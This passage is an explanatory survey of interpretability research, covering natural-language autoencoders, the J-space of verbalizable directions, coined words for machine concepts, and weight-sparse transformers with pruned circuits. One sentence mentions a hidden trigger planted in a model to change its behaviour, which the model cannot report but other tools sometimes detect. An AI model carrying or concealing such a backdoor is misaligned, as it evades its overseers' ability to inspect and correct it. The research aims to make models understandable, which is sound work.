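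A language model's concepts need not all match human ones, because text contains patterns its writers never noticed and a model may need intermediate steps that appear nowhere in the text. Some language models, for example, arrange numbers on a helix, an unfamiliar arrangement, though one mathematicians can describe. There is less reason to expect a match in models trained on data other than text. An electronic nose records a smell as the changing responses of several gas sensors, and a network trained on these responses might sort smells in ways that match no word in any language.

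Some people expect the remaining gap to close as models improve, since today's models share far more concepts with people than early ones did. Hewitt and colleagues disagree, because a model that surpasses people will probably rely on ideas that people don't have. Both predictions are extrapolations, but two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 provide more direct evidence by measuring how much of a model's activity can be described in words.

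### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, put ordinary text where a sparse autoencoder has its list of features. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, receives the activity h from one layer at one position and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version, ĥ, close to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

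1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activity, so always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. If the activity is (3, 1), the average is (1, 1) and the rebuilt version is (2, 1), then the squared error is 4 for the average and 1 for the rebuilt version, so the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score of one for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training. Descriptions of a few hundred words therefore left between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in activity unexplained.

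The unexplained part doesn't measure xeno-representations, because the descriptions were limited to about 500 tokens, the verbaliser made mistakes, and scores were still rising slowly with more training. The part that the autoencoders did explain doesn't measure human understanding either. Activity depends heavily on the text a model is reading, and the descriptions often summarised or quoted that text. A reconstructor can use such a summary to reconstruct much of the activity without any account of what the model does with the text.

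The two copies might also have used words as a private code. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The training procedure helped keep the verbaliser's descriptions readable. The verbaliser first learned from summaries Claude had written, and a penalty discouraged it from drifting away from readable text. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the scores kept rising, so rebuilding the activity does not in itself require readable language. The garbled text may still have carried familiar information, as an encrypted shopping list does.

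The researchers ran a stronger check on the descriptions by editing one. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activity mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice in the description, rebuilt the activity from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then completed the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. However, the descriptions contained many false details and were more reliable about general themes than specifics.

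Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. Their example is a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model to change its behaviour. Other tools can sometimes detect a trigger that the model can't report. The person who planted the trigger could easily describe it, so a model's failure to express something doesn't mean that people lack the concept.

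### The words a model is ready to say

The second method finds the part of a model's activity that most directly affects what it could say. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change to the activity in one layer affects the final layer, now or later in the text, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

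J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying J by the output weights for a word gives a direction in the layer. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that word at some point. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that such small combinations of these directions can express.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity. When the researchers split a model's recorded representation of a concept into parts inside and outside the J-space, the inside part made up a median of only 6–7%. Yet this small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the part inside the J-space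 moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger part outside it.

The J-space also mattered for silent reasoning. When researchers asked the model for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", its J-space contained "spider", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 similar questions, swapping the part of the intermediate concept inside the J-space changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the part outside did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the J-space.

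Sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concerned grammar and low-level bookkeeping, so the 90% of a model's activity that lies there should not be assumed to be alien. When a model continued a passage with regular line breaks, for example, it kept a simple count of the characters in each line, but no numbers appeared in its J-space. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the next break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same change turned the answer from 46 to 65.

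These experiments fit Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hope that whatever matters most to a model's behaviour is expressible. But they are an easy test, because the researchers chose questions whose intermediate steps had names. The method also has an extreme form of the bias that Pierucci and colleagues describe. Each direction corresponds to one token in the model's vocabulary, so a distinction without a word can appear only as a set of seemingly unrelated words. The J-space researchers sometimes found lists of words that they couldn't make sense of. They haven't studied these lists systematically, and don't know whether they were noise, concepts that need several words, or something the researchers failed to recognise.

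### Coining words for machine concepts

If existing words are the obstacle, people could invent new ones. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word would make a machine's concept easier to discuss and combine with others, and would discourage people from assuming they already understand it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Calling the machine's version something such as "sentiment-M" would remind people that it may differ from what they mean by sentiment.

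Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. In one test, they had the model Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Asking for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense produced enthusiastic, elaborate writing, while asking for the opposite produced refusals. Gemma scored the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2, so the word captured some of what Gemma scores highly, but the effect was modest.

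People still have to learn what such a word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery or very short answers, and asked the model, Gemma, to describe each word in English. They then replaced each word with its description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behavior, and the descriptions produced 83%. Results varied widely, and for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the description produced only 32%.

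One synonym Gemma gave for a word that meant "in a single sentence" was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

The concept here is brevity, which everyone understands, though "lack" is an odd name for it. But the example shows a weakness in tests that use one model to check another's descriptions. Both models can interpret a word in a way that a human reader would miss, so a description that works on a model may still mislead a person.

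The researchers also trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. People can state this rule and compute which answers satisfy it, but they may not be able to recognise those answers by reading them. This is closer to a case of locating a concept without being able to interpret it, although the researchers chose the concept rather than discovering it inside a model.

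### The search for an example

Nobody appears to have found a xeno-representation that passes the test. Pierucci and colleagues propose a programme for finding one and illustrate it with imagined cases. In one, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. People might call this "a broken expectation", but the feature might represent something more precise. In another, researchers gradually shift a model's activity from love towards Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and find consistent behaviour at the midpoint. Researchers would also have to rule out a mixture in the second case, since a point halfway between two concepts may have some of the effects of each.

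The unreadable lists from the J-space may point to distinctions that have no human name, but nobody has shown that the lists recur or affect what the model does. Outside language models, the AlphaZero concept behind the queen sacrifice is a stronger candidate, because nobody could say exactly what its positions had in common. But Schut and colleagues didn't show that altering that part of the network changes how AlphaZero plays, so the concept hasn't met the second condition.

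Even a structure that met all three conditions could turn out to have a simple description. The patterns inside the modular multiplication networks might have met all three until *The Discrete-Log Clock* put the numbers in a different order.

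## Transformers forced to have few connections

If networks are hard to understand because nothing limits how their parts connect, imposing a limit should make them easier to understand. Penalizing wiring had this effect in some small networks, but none was a working language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a stricter limit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers to predict Python code while holding almost all weights at zero, which effectively removes those connections.

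### Training with most weights at zero

After each ordinary training step, the program keeps only the entries farthest from zero in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with every connection in place, and the program removes more and more of them over roughly the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero. The program also sets three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

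In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands. Spreading a concept across many neurons takes many connections, so the limit favours solutions that keep each concept in one place. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that the limit guarantees a model without interference weights, the useless connections that Turner and colleagues found between overlapping features.

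### Pruning a model to one circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then searched each model for the part that does each task. They divided the model into nodes, which are single neurons or single channels that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A pruning program gives every node an on–off switch and trains the switches to minimise

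task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of keeping a node. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation, so it carries no information about the current input. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit can be intractable, so the program only looks for a small one.

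At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code about as well. Part of this gap comes from counting edges, because the same set of nodes will have fewer edges in a model where most weights are zero. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models had no advantage.

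Gao and colleagues also found that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task when every other node is frozen at its average, and necessary if freezing only the circuit ruins performance. Pruning already selects for sufficiency, so the necessity test is more independent evidence.

### A circuit that closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a number from the current position, the query q, with a number from each position so far, the key k. The head then averages a third number, the value v, giving more weight to positions where q × k is large:

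output = Σ v e^(qk) / Σ e^(qk)

The circuit works as follows.

1. A neuron in the first layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Gao and colleagues call it the quote detector.
2. Another neuron in that layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. They call it the quote type classifier.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head gives most weight to the opening mark and copies its type to the last position.
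4. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

Suppose q × k is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets 148/(148 + 20), or 88%, of the weight. If the classifier gives 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the output is 0.88 or −0.88.

Every part of the circuit has a job that can be named, and a programmer might have written something similar. The names are less reliable outside this task. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. When the researchers checked the nodes on the full range of training data, only some kept a single meaning.

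The circuit for closing nested lists is a better test of legibility, because its description led to predictions that nobody would have made from the task alone. A list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another turns that average, which is not a true count of the open brackets, into a yes-or-no answer about whether two closing brackets are needed.

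An average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat. The unpruned sparse model did, and so did dense models of similar ability. They also made the unpruned sparse model close a flat list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

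The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, these two and one that tracks the type of a variable. They chose all three because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. They explained the third only partially.

### Circuits that pruning can invent

Drori repeated the pruning experiments and found that a small, readable circuit could misrepresent the model it came from. The ordinary task was to complete sentences such as "when rita went to the woods" with "she", or with "he" for a male name. Drori changed the required answers to nonsensical ones, "when" for female names and "is" for male names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task took about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsensical task was only a little harder to find.

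Removing nodes changes the inputs to the remaining ones, and some of them took on new roles. One node separated questions from statements only after pruning. In another circuit, an attention head singled out the name in the sentence before pruning but gave every token equal weight afterward.

Drori also pruned a model on sentences with two people of opposite sex, where the correct pronoun always refers to the first. A circuit can get these right by matching the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model was also right on 81% of sentences where both people had the same sex, so it can't have relied on choosing the opposite of the second person's sex. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on this, and they failed on those sentences.

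Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training is flawed. The experiments also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. However, Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, which requires that a discarded node could take any of its normal values without affecting the result. One commenter on Drori's essay suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch back on, so that a circuit could not depend on a convenient set of deletions.

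The successful predictions about long lists are stronger evidence than the size of the circuits, because Gao and colleagues checked those predictions on the unpruned model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when single weights matter, rather than starting from a chosen task as pruning does. They removed a weight, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

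Each rule then faced two checks. For the recovery check, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If L₀ is the normal loss, L₁ the loss without the weight and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

The inverse check uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1.

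They called a weight interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75 and the inverse at most 0.25. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would recover everything without explaining anything. They tested the model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the ordinary dense model Pythia-70m.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
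|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison because both learned from the same stories. The sparse model did about six times as well as the other on the strictest test. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but never changed the ranking of the models.

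The method also showed finer distinctions than a neuron's label would. In the model from Gao and colleagues, one neuron responds mainly to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

The result is weaker evidence about dense models than the table suggests. A dense model can spread one function over many weights, so that none has much effect alone, and a neuron could have a clear function even if none of its weights did. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test, though some may have failed only because the rules could describe little beyond nearby tokens. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

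### The price of few connections

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues attribute much of this difference to hardware. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered through a table. On one leading chip, the circuits built for solid blocks do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Better software would narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

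At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because more possible connections are available during training. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list this as an unsolved problem.

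*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models can match the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations when training text is scarce. The work aimed at efficiency rather than readability, and fewer operations don't necessarily take a chip less time.

Limiting activity may be a less resource-intensive way to make a model readable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. Another language model described a sample of neurons and then used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 67% for those in a dense model with equally wide layers. Guessing would give 50%. In their models,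 cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the readable layers. Each dense neuron came to mix about 150 of the original ones, so nearly the same function can exist in both a readable and an unreadable form. They also tried to recover the known neurons with a sparse autoencoder, but the closest directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 to the true ones. A related tool that learns to reproduce the layer's calculation reached 0.71. When features extracted from a dense model are unreadable, the cause may therefore be partly the tool and not only the model.

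### Bridges to dense models

People mostly want to understand the dense models they already use, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model linked to an existing dense one by "bridges" before every attention layer and every multilayer perceptron. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges to make these conversions accurate, and to match the dense model's outputs when text is processed partly by one model and partly by the other.

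The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks, using four-layer models. In the first, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for quote type to the value it would have for a single mark, and used the decoder to convert this into a change in the dense model's activity. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", which ends in a colon. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

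So the bridges can carry at least two simple distinctions from one model to the other. This doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit, and the sparse model was trained to match the dense one in any case.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer, without bridges between them, to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The circuits in the dense version and in one with 75% of its weights at zero shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than chance would produce. The overlap between their attention heads looked high but fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. A circuit diagram from a sparse model therefore can't be assumed to match the circuit in a dense one, though the two models may still carry out the same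 method with different components.

Other researchers start from the dense model itself. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a table of weights W with the product of two tables that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. With all 48 main weight tables replaced and the nonzero values then adjusted, GPT-2 Small, an older language model, had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. This took 20.6 million tokens of text, while training the sparse model from the start took 2.9 billion.

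The circuits that Yan and colleagues found in the sparse-trained model failed the necessity test on two of four tasks, where removing them did almost no harm. Circuits found with their own method passed on all four. However, the sparse model in this comparison kept about a third of its weights, far more than the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues, so it may not have had the same advantages. Yan and colleagues also applied their method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its tables.

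Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models to use as few attention links between tokens as possible while keeping the loss within a set limit. A model with 7 billion parameters, much larger than any Gao and colleagues trained, kept 0.44% of its links while its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. However, the method leaves the weights dense, so the neurons may be as hard to interpret as before.

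Some dense models may need less untangling than these projects assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as the features from sparse autoencoders. This agrees with findings by Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire.

### Simple tasks and hard ones

The sparse models show that a training constraint can make some circuits much easier to read. They give little reason to think that every computation would divide into human concepts under the same constraint. People chose the 20 tasks to be simple and unambiguous. Python is a human invention with explicit rules about quotation marks and brackets. Language models wrote all the training code, and the researchers made part of it especially simple and repetitive.

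Circuit size is also only a proxy for how understandable a circuit is. A circuit with ten edges could contain a node whose function nobody can name, just as a modular network can contain a module with no short description. In the more complex circuits, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also did other things. Even for these small models, OpenAI acknowledges that "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted". Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour to need very large circuits, which people may need AI to interpret. They also allow that more capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

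Sheng and Fu's results give an early indication of what happens when tasks get harder. Some of the proofs they used needed a single logical rule, while others combined several. The circuits for combined proofs included components that weren't in the circuits for the individual rules. When Sheng and Fu disabled these extra components in a sparse model, the model got worse at combined proofs but could still do most of the single-rule ones. Someone who had named every part of the single-rule circuits would still need to work out what the extra components did.
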